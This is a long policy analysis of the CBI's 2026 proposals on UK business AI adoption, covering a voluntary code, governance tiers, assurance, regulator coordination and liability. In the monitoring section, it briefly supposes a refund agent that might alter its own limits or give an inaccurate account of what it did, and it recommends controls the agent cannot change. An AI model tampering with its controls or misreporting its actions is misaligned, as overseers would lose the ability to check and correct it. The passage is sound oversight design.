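The TUC believes that excluding workers from decisions about technology is a barrier to adoption, and it wants more than an invitation to talks. In 2024 it published a draft bill that would require employers to consult staff and unions before using AI for high-risk decisions, such as hiring and dismissal, and would give people the right to a human review of those decisions. The CBI's approach is entirely voluntary and lets each firm decide how to involve its staff.

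Workers should have a seat for practical reasons. They hold much of the useful knowledge about where time goes in a warehouse or a claims office, and they can make a new system fail by quietly ignoring it. The UK government says firms adopted earlier technologies faster and more effectively when workers had a say in how the technology was used. The collection published by the British Chambers of Commerce (2026) includes a chapter by the technology entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub titled "To reimagine the future of work we need to listen to workers".

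Employers might object that unions do not speak for most of the people concerned. Roughly one private-sector employee in eight belongs to a union, and the share is lower in the small firms that most need help. But the CBI also speaks for many people who have never attended its meetings, since most of the firms it represents belong only through trade associations. Employers might also fear that a group with union members would argue about redundancies and never get to adoption, but staff will worry about redundancies whether or not the group discusses them.

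The government has already used a different arrangement for its £20 million Early Careers Jobs Alliance, which is meant to protect entry-level jobs as AI spreads. The alliance's co-chairs are Gallagher, the digital Champion, and Mike Clancy, general secretary of Prospect, a union for specialist and technical staff. It starts in the digital sector, and ministers want it to become a model for others. The delivery group could also have a union co-chair, which would bring it much closer to the partnership the press release describes.

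### What has happened since August

By early December there was no public sign that anyone had set up the delivery group. Narayan did not commit to it when replying in August. In October the CBI said in a statement on the government's new AI plans that business "stands ready to work with government on the detail and implementation", but did not mention the group it had proposed.

Those plans were part of the autumn Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an extra £23 million over three years for the AI Economics Institute, which should help with measurement. It also promised £30 million for partnerships between mayors, universities, colleges and firms on local adoption, including help for SMEs. These partnerships are similar to the local support the CBI had asked for.

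techUK puts the whole AI package at more than £700 million, of which over £415 million is for security. Another £128 million is meant for growth, including £60 million for work within government. By these figures, the local partnerships, which are the clearest help for ordinary firms, get about 4% of the total. All three are in Yorkshire, and techUK says they will need to produce pilots that other regions can copy. techUK also found nothing in the growth funding that would reduce what firms pay upfront to adopt AI.

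The British Chambers of Commerce made the same complaint on 4 November. Its director general, Shevaun Haviland, called business adoption "the missing piece of the AI jigsaw" and asked for a strategy to encourage investment, improve skills and regulate for safety, ABC Money reports. The Chambers also published estimates of what adoption could be worth by the end of 2031, based on scenarios from Anthropic, which sells AI:

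| Scenario | Share of work tasks affected by 2030 | Productivity gain on those tasks | Tasks multiplied by gain | Published effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 4% | 35% | 1.4% | About 2% |
| High | 12% | 57% | 6.8% | Over 10% |

The fourth column is a simple check in the style of Daron Acemoglu's estimate. In both scenarios the published effect is about 50% larger than this direct gain, so the rest must come from other effects in the model, such as extra investment. The high scenario also requires AI to reach three times as many tasks as the moderate one. The 10% figure made the headline, although Haviland rightly presented it as an opportunity that was "not guaranteed".

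Another business taskforce, Project SAIL (Sovereign AI Leadership), had reported in October. It called for a "Prosperity Compact" between government, business, regions and citizens within 12 months. ITPro's *A big tech taskforce has unveiled a blueprint for UK AI leadership* says SAIL's backers include executives at Microsoft, Cisco, the data-centre company Nscale and BT, which was also on the CBI's taskforce. SAIL pays more attention to infrastructure than the CBI does. It found that about 93% of the data-centre capacity waiting for a grid connection is in the two largest size bands, and it wants a service within BIST to help councils plan medium-sized sites that Britain could build sooner.

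SAIL's chair, Steve Rigby, said the aim was not "another strategy document", and the CBI had similarly said that Britain's challenge was no longer forming a strategy. By November, the CBI, techUK, SAIL and the Chambers had each offered to help the government deliver. Their requests overlapped, but each had its own plan for collaboration. A minister could reasonably ask them to agree on one short list of requests before creating a body to coordinate the government's side.

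Narayan has kept talking to business about adoption through other channels. *From ambition to action*, published by the think tank Re:State on 3 December, reports on a discussion at the Labour Party conference with the minister and the software company Workday. It describes a significant gap between individuals' use of AI and meaningful improvements in productivity, and concludes that firms need skills, infrastructure and investment to build AI into their processes. Hardly anyone in this debate now disagrees with that diagnosis, but it does little to settle who should pay for what firms need.

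The prime minister's attention has moved towards safety. At the end of November Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, to pursue the benefits of AI while managing its risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* is mostly about AI systems that could improve themselves without human control. It also covers a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were still under way. The committee could help the CBI by settling disputes between departments that a junior working group could not. But ministers will also have to divide their time between helping builders and shopkeepers and dealing with much more alarming subjects.

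## The proposed voluntary code and public pledge

The CBI and Oliver Wyman also see public worry about AI as a business problem. They argue that firms will run AI at scale only if managers are confident enough to invest in it and customers and staff are confident enough to deal with it. They say good governance speeds up adoption by giving all three that confidence. Their main proposal for spreading good governance is a voluntary Responsible AI Adoption Code, with a public pledge for firms to sign.

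### Public opinion is hardening

The CBI relies on two polls. In one, 41% of British adults believed AI would benefit them. In the other, 72% of people said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI.

The 41% figure comes from an ONS (2025) survey of 3,308 adults in August 2025. Only 20% disagreed, so optimists outnumbered pessimists by about two to one. The ONS figures for June 2026, released a month before the CBI report, support the CBI's argument better.

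| Will AI benefit you? | November 2023 | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 38% | 41% | 36% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 47% | 39% | 37% |
| Disagree | 14% | 20% | 27% |

The share of people expecting to benefit has barely moved since 2023, while the share who disagree has almost doubled. The ONS also found that 38% of adults think AI brings more risks than benefits, up from 25% in August 2024.

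Even so, firms' use of AI almost tripled between September 2023 and June 2026. Firms have therefore not needed public trust to adopt AI so far, though most of this use is light and customers may never see it. Trust should matter more once firms put AI in front of the public. In June, 27% of adults said they would trust AI with customer service, and only 7% with business decisions. Adults were also less comfortable with businesses using data to find patterns and trends than with the public sector doing so (54% compared with 75%), according to DSIT's public engagement survey for 2025/26.

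The 72% figure is better evidence for legislation than for a voluntary code. It comes from *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a data and AI think tank, ran with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024. Respondents could choose several things that would make them more comfortable with AI. The most common choice was laws and regulations (72%, up from 62% two years earlier), followed by procedures for appealing against AI's decisions (65%) and information about how AI had made them (61%).

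### What firms would sign

The CBI and Oliver Wyman want the first version of the code to be light, with shared principles, plain-language guidance, a self-assessment and references to existing standards. It would cover accountability, data governance, transparency, human oversight and how to respond when something goes wrong. Toolkits for particular industries, worked examples and templates might follow.

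If enough firms took part, the code could lead to a formal system of checks run by industry. Public bodies could count a firm's adherence in its favour when awarding contracts, and investors and insurers could recognise it too. Oliver Wyman's owner, Marsh, is well placed to estimate how much signing might save a firm on insurance premiums, but the report gives no figure.

The report justifies the code by arguing that firms are solving the same problems separately. Large firms write their own rules, while small ones often have nobody to write them. Many firms also find it hard to apply existing international principles, including those of the OECD and the G7, to daily decisions. One taskforce member described staff who just wanted a policy listing the tasks they could use AI for.

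The CBI is less committed to the code than its press release suggests. There, it calls on industry, government and civil society to "develop" a code, but in the report it proposes only to "explore" one with an unnamed "independent and credible convener". In the list of its own commitments at the end, the CBI promises even less. It says it will explore shared principles, and mentions neither a code nor a pledge.

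An independent convener is sensible, since unions and consumers might doubt rules that an employers' lobby group wrote for its own members.

### A cyber pledge six weeks old

The CBI says a "proven model" already exists in cyber security. The Cyber Governance Code of Practice sets out what company boards should do about cyber risks, and firms can commit to it publicly through the Cyber Resilience Pledge. But ministers launched the pledge on 7 July 2026, six weeks before the CBI published its report, so there had been little time to see whether it works.

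Signatories to the UK government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge declaration* (2026) promise to carry out every action in the code and to train all board members within three months and then every year. They also agree to register within one month for Early Warning, a free service from the National Cyber Security Centre, and to require Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate, in their supply chains.

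Large companies were slow to sign. The Record's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* reports that the pledge launched with 70 signatories, including 20 major government suppliers invited through a separate charter. Fewer than 15 were in the FTSE 350, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, although ministers had written to the chair and chief executive of every company in the index eight months earlier.

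The pledge had roughly 170 signatories by 6 October, judging by updates to the official list, the UK government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge* (2026). The new signatories included Tesco, Harrods and BT, but many were IT and security firms, for which signing is also a form of advertising. The UK government's *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge Pack* presents the pledge as a way for organisations to stand out from competitors. By early November more than 230 businesses had signed, according to Entrepreneur United Kingdom's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands*.

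Cyber Essentials has been running for longer and gives a better idea of how far a voluntary standard can spread. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* reports a record 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026. Even if each had gone to a different SME, they would have covered only about 1% of Britain's 5.7 million. Nearly three-quarters of the basic certificates were renewals.

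The government says organisations with the certificate are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. The security measures probably explain some of that difference. But careful firms are also more likely to apply, so the figure does not show how much a certificate would help a careless firm.

Ministers have since added a £9.4 million package, described in techUK's *Government launches package to support SMEs with cyber resilience* (2026). Of this, £7 million will pay for certificates and expert advice for small suppliers of firms that have signed the pledge. A large company can now offer its suppliers help when it requires them to get certified. The CBI names no equivalent for AI, such as a cheap certificate that a supermarket could ask a bakery to obtain.

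### Manchester's employment charter

The other precedent is Greater Manchester's Good Employment Charter. It was a tactful choice, since Andy Burnham was mayor there before he became prime minister. The charter covers seven aspects of work, including pay, job security, flexible working and recruitment. Employers join as supporters by committing in writing to improve, and must pass an assessment to become members.

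Rochdale Online's *Celebrating five years of championing good employment practices* (2025) reports that membership grew from six employers in 2020 to 128 by February 2025, with nearly 1,000 supporters, or about one member for every eight supporters. The low ratio may mean that the assessment is demanding, or that many supporters enjoy the reputational benefit without seeking membership.

The OECD credits the charter's success partly to its rigorous monitoring of supporters and to the wide range of organisations that helped design it. Manchester Metropolitan University's *The Greater Manchester Good Employment Charter* (2022) collected data from employees and examined which of the charter's themes most shaped their view of good employment, which can help the organisers improve the charter. To learn whether joining changes how an employer behaves, researchers would need to survey staff before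 and after their employer joins, and compare them with staff at similar employers outside the scheme. The university is also not independent of the charter, because academics from its Centre for Decent Work and Productivity sit on the charter's advisory board and assessment panel.

An AI code would benefit from copying the two levels. A small firm could join by promising to name someone responsible for each AI tool, while a bank could earn full membership by showing an assessor its records and test results. The CBI's first phase has only self-assessment, so a customer could not tell the two firms apart.

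### Would a code change what firms do?

Suppose 100 firms use AI to deal with customers, and 20 of them already check the AI's results and let customers appeal. If only those 20 sign the code, every signatory will follow these practices, but the code won't have changed what any firm does.

The CBI's own diagnosis weakens the case for a pledge. The CBI says that where governance lags, firms usually lack confidence and capability, not willingness. If so, templates and worked examples should help them and a public promise adds little, while unwilling firms can decline to sign.

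A pledge is most likely to work on firms that mean well but keep delaying. A public promise with a date gives managers a reason to act this quarter, and gives staff and journalists grounds to complain if the firm does nothing. The promise has to be specific enough for anyone to check, such as registering for a service within a month, because a claim like "we use AI responsibly" is almost impossible to disprove.

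The organisers could measure the scheme's effect by comparing signatories with similar firms outside it. One metric they could use, from the CBI's draft scorecard for 2031, is the share of high-impact AI systems with a documented risk assessment, an accountable person, monitoring, an incident plan and, where appropriate, an independent check.

### The case for binding rules

A voluntary code protects people only from firms that sign it. A job applicant cannot easily avoid an employer's screening software and may never learn that it rejected her. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 88% of people thought it important that government or regulators, and not just private companies, could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. In later polling for the institute, covered in CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*, 89% supported an independent AI regulator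 with enforcement powers.

Imogen Parker of the institute uses the CBI's argument about trust to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Great (public) expectations* (2025), she argues that AI must be "safe before sale" if the public is to trust it and firms are to deploy it. Law would also stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. In the British Chambers of Commerce collection, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, includes regulation and the capacity to enforce it among the conditions for sharing AI's benefits widely.

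The CBI answers that Britain already has binding rules. Data protection, equality, consumer, employment and safety law apply to decisions firms make with AI. The businesses it consulted like Britain's position between the lightly regulated United States and the European Union, whose AI Act sets rules across industries. Employers could also argue that a new law would cost small firms the most, because they have no compliance staff, and that Parliament might write it around products that would be out of date by the time it took effect.

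Existing law deals better with visible harms than with hidden ones. Equality law forbids discrimination by a screening tool, but a rejected applicant has to suspect the tool before she can complain. Data protection law gives people some rights over important decisions that software makes alone. A wider duty to tell applicants when AI is used and offer them a human review, similar to the right in the TUC's draft bill, would cover much of what existing law misses. It would not burden firms that use AI for low-risk tasks such as tidying up emails, for which voluntary guidance is enough.

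A general AI law has looked unlikely for some time. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. But Hersey (2025), in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*, reports that in December 2025 the technology minister effectively dismissed an overarching AI bill for the foreseeable future.

A voluntary code could still lead to legislation. Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, told The Record that British cyber policy often moves from a code of practice to a voluntary pledge and then to regulation. If too few firms sign, ministers can argue that they have to regulate. Firms that want to avoid an AI act therefore have good reason to make a voluntary code work.

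### Who is responsible inside the firm?

Whatever happens to the code, the CBI wants firms to improve their own governance. The board should set the firm's risk appetite, meaning how much risk it will accept in return for the benefits, but it need not approve every AI tool. For example, a retailer's board might tolerate £500 a week in mistaken refunds in return for faster service, but forbid software from rejecting job applicants without a person's agreement.

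Responsibility for each use then follows the "three lines of defence", an arrangement that many large companies already use for other risks. For a tool that screens job applications, it would work like this:

1. The head of recruitment owns the tool, decides what it is for and manages it from day to day.
2. Legal, data protection and security specialists set the conditions for using it and challenge the head of recruitment's decisions.
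3. Internal auditors, who work for neither group, check whether the arrangement is operating as intended and report to the board.

A 40-person firm has no internal auditors. The CBI suggests that small firms use a simpler version of the same approach, with a clear owner, some challenge from another person and a regular review.

The CBI and Oliver Wyman propose that the amount of checking depend on the risk. Low-risk uses would get fast approval and clear rules, while medium-risk uses would get a structured assessment and monitoring. High-risk uses would also need senior approval, testing, documentation and human oversight. The table applies these tiers to three common tools, including the refund system at the invented online retailer.

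| | Meeting summariser | Refund agent | Job application screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely tier | Low | Medium | High |
| What could go wrong | It records a decision that nobody made | It pays the wrong customers, or refuses the right ones, hundreds of times a day | It rejects good candidates, perhaps more often from one ethnic group |
| Can the firm put it right? | Yes, by correcting the notes | Usually, at some cost | Rarely, once someone else has the job |
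| Before use | Approve the supplier and say which meetings staff may record | Run a limited trial and cap automatic refunds at £30 | Test for bias, keep records and get a senior manager's approval |
| During use | Someone who was there reads the summary | Supervisors check a daily sample | Recruiters reread a random sample of rejected applications |

A tool's tier depends on how a firm uses it, so a summariser that is harmless in a weekly sales meeting becomes much riskier in secret merger talks. Firms could also disagree about the refund agent's tier, because the CBI says elsewhere that systems affecting customers need heavier controls. The CBI lists nine factors, such as how sensitive the data is and whether the firm can reverse the harm, but does not explain how to weigh them. Worked examples would be one of the most useful parts of the code.

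Human oversight also has to be real, which the CBI says depends on whether someone has the authority, training and confidence to overrule the system. In practice, that person also needs enough time. A recruiter who must approve 500 rejections in an hour has about seven seconds for each and will probably agree with nearly all of them.

### Watching an agent after approval

An AI agent can pass every test before launch and still go wrong later, because its supplier updates the model, another system changes or customers learn how to trick it. The CBI therefore recommends continuous monitoring instead of a single approval.

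Suppose the retailer's agent pays 250 refunds a day, averaging £20. After an update by the supplier, the agent starts treating parcels due the next day as late and wrongly pays another 100 refunds a day. This costs £2,000 a day, so if the retailer reviewed the system only every three months, it could lose about £180,000.

Suppose supervisors check one refund in ten and suspend the agent if they find more than three errors in a day. Their sample of 35 would contain about ten mistaken refunds, so they would almost certainly suspend it on the first day. Clerks could handle refunds by hand while the supplier restored the earlier version. A contract that required the supplier to announce updates would also let the retailer test each update before it went live.

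Supervisors also need to check some refusals. An agent that turned away customers with valid claims would appear to be saving money, and supervisors could not spot the mistake from the payment records alone.

These controls work only if the agent cannot alter them. The £30 limit should be set in the payment system, which the agent has no permission to change. Supervisors should also take their sample from the payment records, not from the agent's account of what it did.

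### Certificates and tests

Customers cannot inspect a firm's controls themselves, which creates a market for AI assurance. The CBI and Oliver Wyman distinguish between checking how a firm manages AI and testing how well a particular system performs.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, belongs to the first kind. In January 2026 the UK Accreditation Service, which checks the organisations that issue certificates, gave the British Standards Institution the first accreditation to certify firms against it. The CBI says awareness of the standard is still uneven, particularly outside large regulated firms.

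A certificate can show that an employer has a sound process for managing its screening tool, but not that the tool is fair. To check fairness, a tester could submit 500 pairs of applications that are identical except for names suggesting different ethnic backgrounds. If the tool shortlisted 200 applicants with one set of names and 150 with the other, it would have a serious problem.

Performance tests are harder to standardise than process checks, because the right test for a screening tool is useless for a refund agent. The results also go out of date when the supplier changes the model or the employer starts recruiting for different jobs. Process checks stay valid for longer and can ensure that somebody repeats the tests. The CBI wants Britain to develop both, and warns firms against treating certification as a box to tick. Yet its scorecard measure for 2031 mostly assesses whether firms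 have documents and procedures, so a country could score well even if its AI systems performed badly.

The CBI hopes assurance will become an export industry. It cites a government estimate that the British market was worth about £1 billion in gross value added in 2024 and could reach £18.8 billion by 2035. Gross value added is the value of what an industry produces minus the goods and services it buys in. Reaching £18.8 billion would require growth of about 31% a year for eleven years. At 15% a year, the market would reach only £4.7 billion.

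The government's figure also assumes that the country removes the barriers to adopting AI assurance, so it is a possible result, not the expected one. Some of the income would come from other British firms, which would gain only if the checks prevented expensive failures or won them customers.

The CBI wants assurance to remain voluntary, which makes such rapid growth harder to achieve. Financial auditing is a large industry partly because the law requires bigger companies to have their accounts audited. Insurers, public buyers and large customers could create some of the same demand for AI assurance by insisting on it, and British exporters already have to meet the EU AI Act's requirements. But a small supplier that cannot win a contract without an AI certificate would have little choice about getting one.

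## The proposed "no wrong door" to regulators

A firm with careful controls and an AI certificate can still not know what the law requires. Britain has no single AI act. Laws written for other purposes cover decisions made with AI, and different bodies enforce them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) deals with data protection, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) with discrimination, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) with much of consumer law, and the Health and Safety Executive with safety at work. Employees mostly enforce their own rights through tribunals, and industries such as finance and medicines have their own regulators. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 regulators have responsibilities for AI.

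The CBI and Oliver Wyman want to keep this system. They argue that firms need a "clear and informed point of entry" to it rather than another body that approves AI products. A firm whose AI system falls under several laws may not know whom to ask first, how the requirements fit together, or whether the regulators will all give it the same answer.

### One lender, four regulators

Suppose a lender wants an AI agent to handle complaints and decide which customers in financial difficulty should get a break from repayments. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates lending, so the CMA would probably have little to add. The lender would still have questions for up to four regulators.

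| Regulator | What the lender would ask |
|---|---|
| FCA | Can the agent send a customer the final decision on a complaint? How should it recognise someone who is vulnerable or in hardship? |
| ICO | If an employee approves the agent's proposals, is that enough human involvement? Can the agent use what customers say about their health? |
| EHRC | How should the lender check that the agent treats disabled customers fairly? |
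| Prudential Regulation Authority, if the lender is a bank | How would the bank keep serving customers if its AI supplier failed? |

The regulators' answers may conflict. The FCA would want the agent to notice when a customer is ill or distressed, while the ICO would want it to collect as little sensitive information as possible. If the two replied separately, the lender would have to work out the compromise itself, even if both replies were correct.

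Under the proposal, the Cabinet Office would work with BIST and DCMS on a protocol for all the regulators. The lender's query would then go roughly like this:

1. The lender writes to the ICO, which explains how data protection law is likely to apply and names the other regulators concerned. For a common use, such as a chatbot that gives out opening hours, this first reply might be enough.
2. The ICO refers the remaining questions. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the ICO, the FCA, the CMA and the communications regulator Ofcom, coordinates its own members. The Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO), a government unit that tries to remove outdated rules, brings in the others.
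3. Because the case is new and complicated, the regulators name a case lead, perhaps at the FCA, who gathers their views and tells the lender how they will reach a joint position. The case lead cannot approve the agent or overrule another regulator.
4. The DRCF adds an anonymous account of the case to a public map of AI uses, which also lists the relevant regulators, contacts, usual evidence requirements and expected timelines. The next lender can start there.

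For the longer term, the CBI suggests a publicly owned AI tool that would search laws, guidance and past cases. Regulators would still be responsible for the judgements.

The proposal needs no new institution, but each regulator would need people who understand both AI and the other regulators' work. It also sets no deadline for a first reply or a joint position, which a trial by the DRCF suggests is a serious omission.

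### An advice service that took months

The DRCF ran its AI and Digital Hub for a year from April 2024. The Hub gave free, informal advice to firms with an innovative product that involved at least two of the four member regulators. The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports that 30 firms applied. Of these, 9 got full answers, 11 got partial help, and 10 did not meet the criteria or dropped out.

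The Hub aimed to answer accepted applications within eight weeks, but took between 93 and 169 days (about 13 to 24 weeks). Some of the delay came from arranging meetings and helping firms work out what they needed to ask. Regulators were also still writing some of the relevant guidance, and each had to approve the advice through its own procedures.

Users still found the advice valuable. One said that without it they would have launched in Britain not knowing the rules, and another firm made Britain a priority market after getting its answer. These comments come from firms that received help, so they are weak evidence about those that gave up.

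The Hub cost £1.27 million, including £256,000 to set it up. Its running costs were about £51,000 for each of the 20 firms it helped, though that money also paid for marketing, case studies and an evaluation. A larger service would be cheaper per query, but even at half that cost, 1,000 queries a year would cost about £25 million. This is a good reason to start with the map, because one published answer can help any number of firms.

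The Hub closed because the DRCF had planned it as a one-year pilot. The independent evaluators recommended continuing it on a slightly larger scale, and thought the best value would come from combining individual advice with short projects on particular topics. The DRCF has since started a Thematic Innovation Hub, whose first topic is AI agents. The CBI cites the original pilot as proof that joint advice is valuable, but leaves out how long firms waited for it.

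### A front door for collecting complaints

RIO's pilot, the Front Door, was less like the CBI's proposal than its name suggests. It opened in January 2026 to defence technology and robotics firms. MLex's *UK robotics, defense companies can use Front Door to notify regulatory issues* (2026) reports that the government expected the trial to last four weeks and a full version to open by early summer. A company needing several approvals would be able to work on all of them directly with RIO.

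The first phase in fact lasted nine weeks, and a second, for all science and technology firms, ran from April to June. The Regulatory Innovation Office's *Tell us about regulatory barriers affecting your business* (2026) describes the second phase as a data-collection exercise. The office said it would not follow up every submission, advocate for individual firms or intervene in live decisions, but promised to publish its conclusions in the autumn.

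The information could help ministers find rules that need changing, but the lender might hear nothing after filling in the form. RIO's work on AI has concentrated on healthcare, one of the original priorities listed in techUK's *Regulatory Innovation Office announces two new priority areas and Front Door pilot* (2026). The CBI acknowledges that coordinating AI queries across the economy would extend RIO's remit. RIO's team is also small, and officials planned to use the findings to decide how to manage demand from businesses.

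### The Growth Lab and the ICO's guidance

Better directions to the right regulator will not help where a rule prevents a useful experiment. The King's Speech of 2026 therefore promised a Regulating for Growth Bill. The UK government's guide *Regulatory sandboxes* (July 2026) explains that the bill would let ministers suspend or change legal requirements for a limited time while approved firms test a product on real customers. If the test went well, ministers could ask Parliament to make the change permanent.

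The AI Growth Lab would use these powers for AI products that concern several regulators. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the Lab cannot change any rules until Parliament passes the necessary legislation. In September the Chancellor, John Healey, promised that the powers would be ready to use in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026).

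The lender may not need them, because most of its questions are about what the rules mean, not about a rule that blocks it. It could test the agent under existing law in the FCA's testing programme, the Supercharged Sandbox. Investment Week's *Anthropic joins forces with FCA on Supercharged Sandbox* (2026) reports that the second group of firms would get access to Anthropic's Claude platform.

Guidance from the ICO would be more useful to the lender. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on important decisions that software makes alone. Firms must still tell people about these decisions, let them challenge the result and offer human review. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026 and plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. It had finished neither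 when the CBI reported in August.

The CBI wants the ICO to complete both and add practical examples for AI agents, which can act without a clear point at which a person decides. The lender's agent might ask customers for bank statements, close the cases of those who do not reply, and recommend refusing some of the rest. An employee who approves the final list has no say over the closed cases. The lender needs to know whether closing them counts as an automated decision.

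### Who is responsible when an agent gets it wrong?

The lender will probably buy its model from another company, so it also needs to know which of them is responsible for what. The CBI says responsibility is clearest when it lies with the company that has control. Data protection law already takes a similar approach, giving different duties to a firm that decides how to use personal data and a supplier that handles the data for it.

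For AI, the CBI would generally make the developer responsible for the model's design, safety testing and documentation. The firm using the model would be responsible for the model's purpose, the data the firm supplies, connections to the firm's other systems, human oversight and monitoring. If the lender's agent wrongly refused a payment break because someone had given it last year's hardship policy, the lender would be at fault. If the developer had known that the model often misread figures in long documents but hadn't disclosed it, the developer would bear most of the blame.

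Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a firm's own data, makes the division less clear. Suppose the lender fine-tunes the model on 10,000 past decisions by staff who were too strict with self-employed customers. The lender chose the data, but the extra training may also have weakened safeguards that the developer built in and tested. The developer never saw the finished version, and the lender may not know how to test those safeguards.

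Agents add another difficulty because they can interact with other companies' systems and behave differently after an update. Rebecca Parry of Nottingham Law School argues in Solicitors Journal's *Call for evidence on AI regulation* that existing law mostly assumes whoever decides on an act also carries it out. The DRCF's four members nevertheless agree that existing law applies to agents, as Ashurst's *DRCF* reports, but deciding which company has broken it is harder.

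The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, has published a legal statement on liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales. Private law covers claims between people and firms, such as a customer's claim for compensation, but not fines from regulators. The statement sets out the taskforce's view of existing law, and courts do not have to follow it. The CBI welcomes it as a step towards clarity.

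Under that law an AI agent is not a legal person, so a customer cannot sue it. She would normally claim against the lender, because she has a contract with it. To win a negligence claim against the developer, she would have to prove that it owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused her loss. That is difficult if she cannot examine the model.

Whether the lender can then recover its money depends largely on its contract with the developer. Suppose a fault in the model costs the lender £50,000 in compensation, but the contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees of £20,000. The lender would pay the other £30,000 for a fault it could not have found. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, objects in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the firms that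 use their systems.

The CBI proposes standard documentation for models, common tests, and a way to share test results from developers and the AI Security Institute with the firms that rely on the models. These would help the lender choose a safer model and avoid repeating tests, but they would not give it the bargaining power to get a better contract. When a small firm buys from one of the world's largest companies, each will be held responsible for what it controls only if the law or a regulator requires it.

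### Is finding the right regulator the main problem?

The evidence is mixed on whether navigating the regulators is a main barrier. In DSIT's survey, far fewer firms cited unclear regulation as a serious barrier than cited the lack of a use for AI, though large firms already using AI cited unclear regulation more often. Those firms are also the most likely to need to deal with several regulators at once. The Hub received 30 applications in a year, which does not suggest overwhelming demand, though the DRCF admits that few firms had heard of it.

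Some critics think the rules themselves are the bigger problem. *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) cites survey figures showing that the smallest firms spend about 18 times as much time per employee complying with regulation as medium-sized firms do. A good map would reduce the time an owner spends finding out what the rules require, but not the time spent complying with them.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights agrees with the CBI that the system is fragmented and hard to navigate, but its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for an AI act and a single independent oversight body with the power to punish wrongdoing. Some uses of AI would be illegal, and others that posed a high risk to human rights would need approval in advance. Low-risk systems would face fewer requirements.

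If assessing hardship counted as high risk, the lender would have to wait for permission before launching its agent. In return, it would get a firm decision. The Hub's advice was not binding, so a regulator could later find that the lender had broken the rules. Customers would also have one place to raise concerns about AI. The CBI's "no wrong door" is for businesses, so a customer whom the agent wrongly refused would still have to work out where to complain.

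The ICO told the committee that the problems AI poses for privacy are complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. At a hearing in February, regulators said their greatest hurdle was a lack of resources, Computer Weekly reports. More staff would help under either plan, but a new regulator could take years to set up, so the CBI's protocol is worth trying first if it includes deadlines and money for the regulators. The protocol would not fill the gaps the committee found, such as regulators' lack of power to test AI systems before release. The government had two months to answer the committee's 20 recommendations, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

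### Could a growth duty weaken protection?

The CBI hopes the Regulating for Growth Bill will make regulators more helpful. The bill would strengthen their duty to consider economic growth and let ministers issue "strategic steers" on how to apply it. According to Pinsent Masons, the government says this will give growth more weight "without undermining regulators' core objectives", such as safety.

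A regulator with too few staff and a minister pressing for growth may answer firms' queries before it investigates customers' complaints. It is also unclear how far ministers' influence would extend. Chris Carr, who worked on proposals for an earlier regulators bill, writes in Long Finance's *The Regulating For Growth Bill* that ministers' steers might cover only the growth duty or might cover other subjects too.

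The CBI replies that supporting growth means helping firms to understand and meet standards, not lowering them. That is convincing when the FCA explains its hardship rules to the lender, since customers also benefit, but less so if the lender asks to drop human review of refusals because reviewers are expensive. The regulator then has to choose between the lender's savings and the customer's protection.

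The Growth Lab raises the same issue more directly, because its purpose is to relax rules. In a House of Lords exchange in March, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), the Liberal Democrat Earl Russell asked whether safety obligations would be among the "red lines" that the Lab could never change. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the Lab would have safeguards. Listing the protected rules in the bill would give customers a firmer guarantee, and firms like the lender would know which requests are not worth making.

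## The proposed AI literacy standard and help for workers

Requiring a person to review an AI agent's decisions protects customers only if that person can tell when the agent is wrong. The CBI and Oliver Wyman call this skill oversight and judgement, one of four kinds of skill they want British workers to have. The table shows how all four apply to the imaginary engineering firm, which drafts quotations with AI and is testing a camera that spots faulty parts.

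| Kind of skill | What it covers | At the engineering firm |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday literacy | Knowing what AI can and cannot do, and using it for ordinary tasks | Sales staff draft quotations without pasting in a customer's confidential drawings |
| Oversight and judgement | Checking results and managing risks | An inspector notices that the camera misses cracks in poor light |
| Leadership | Choosing where to use AI, redesigning work and planning retraining | The managing director decides whether the other three production lines need cameras |
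| Specialist work | Building, connecting and monitoring AI systems | A contractor links the three systems that hold the firm's drawings |

The CBI argues that almost every worker needs everyday AI literacy and some judgement, but that firms gain most from training people for particular roles. Few workers need specialist skills, and a small firm can buy these from a supplier as long as someone at the firm knows enough to question the supplier.

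### Confidence figures from early 2024

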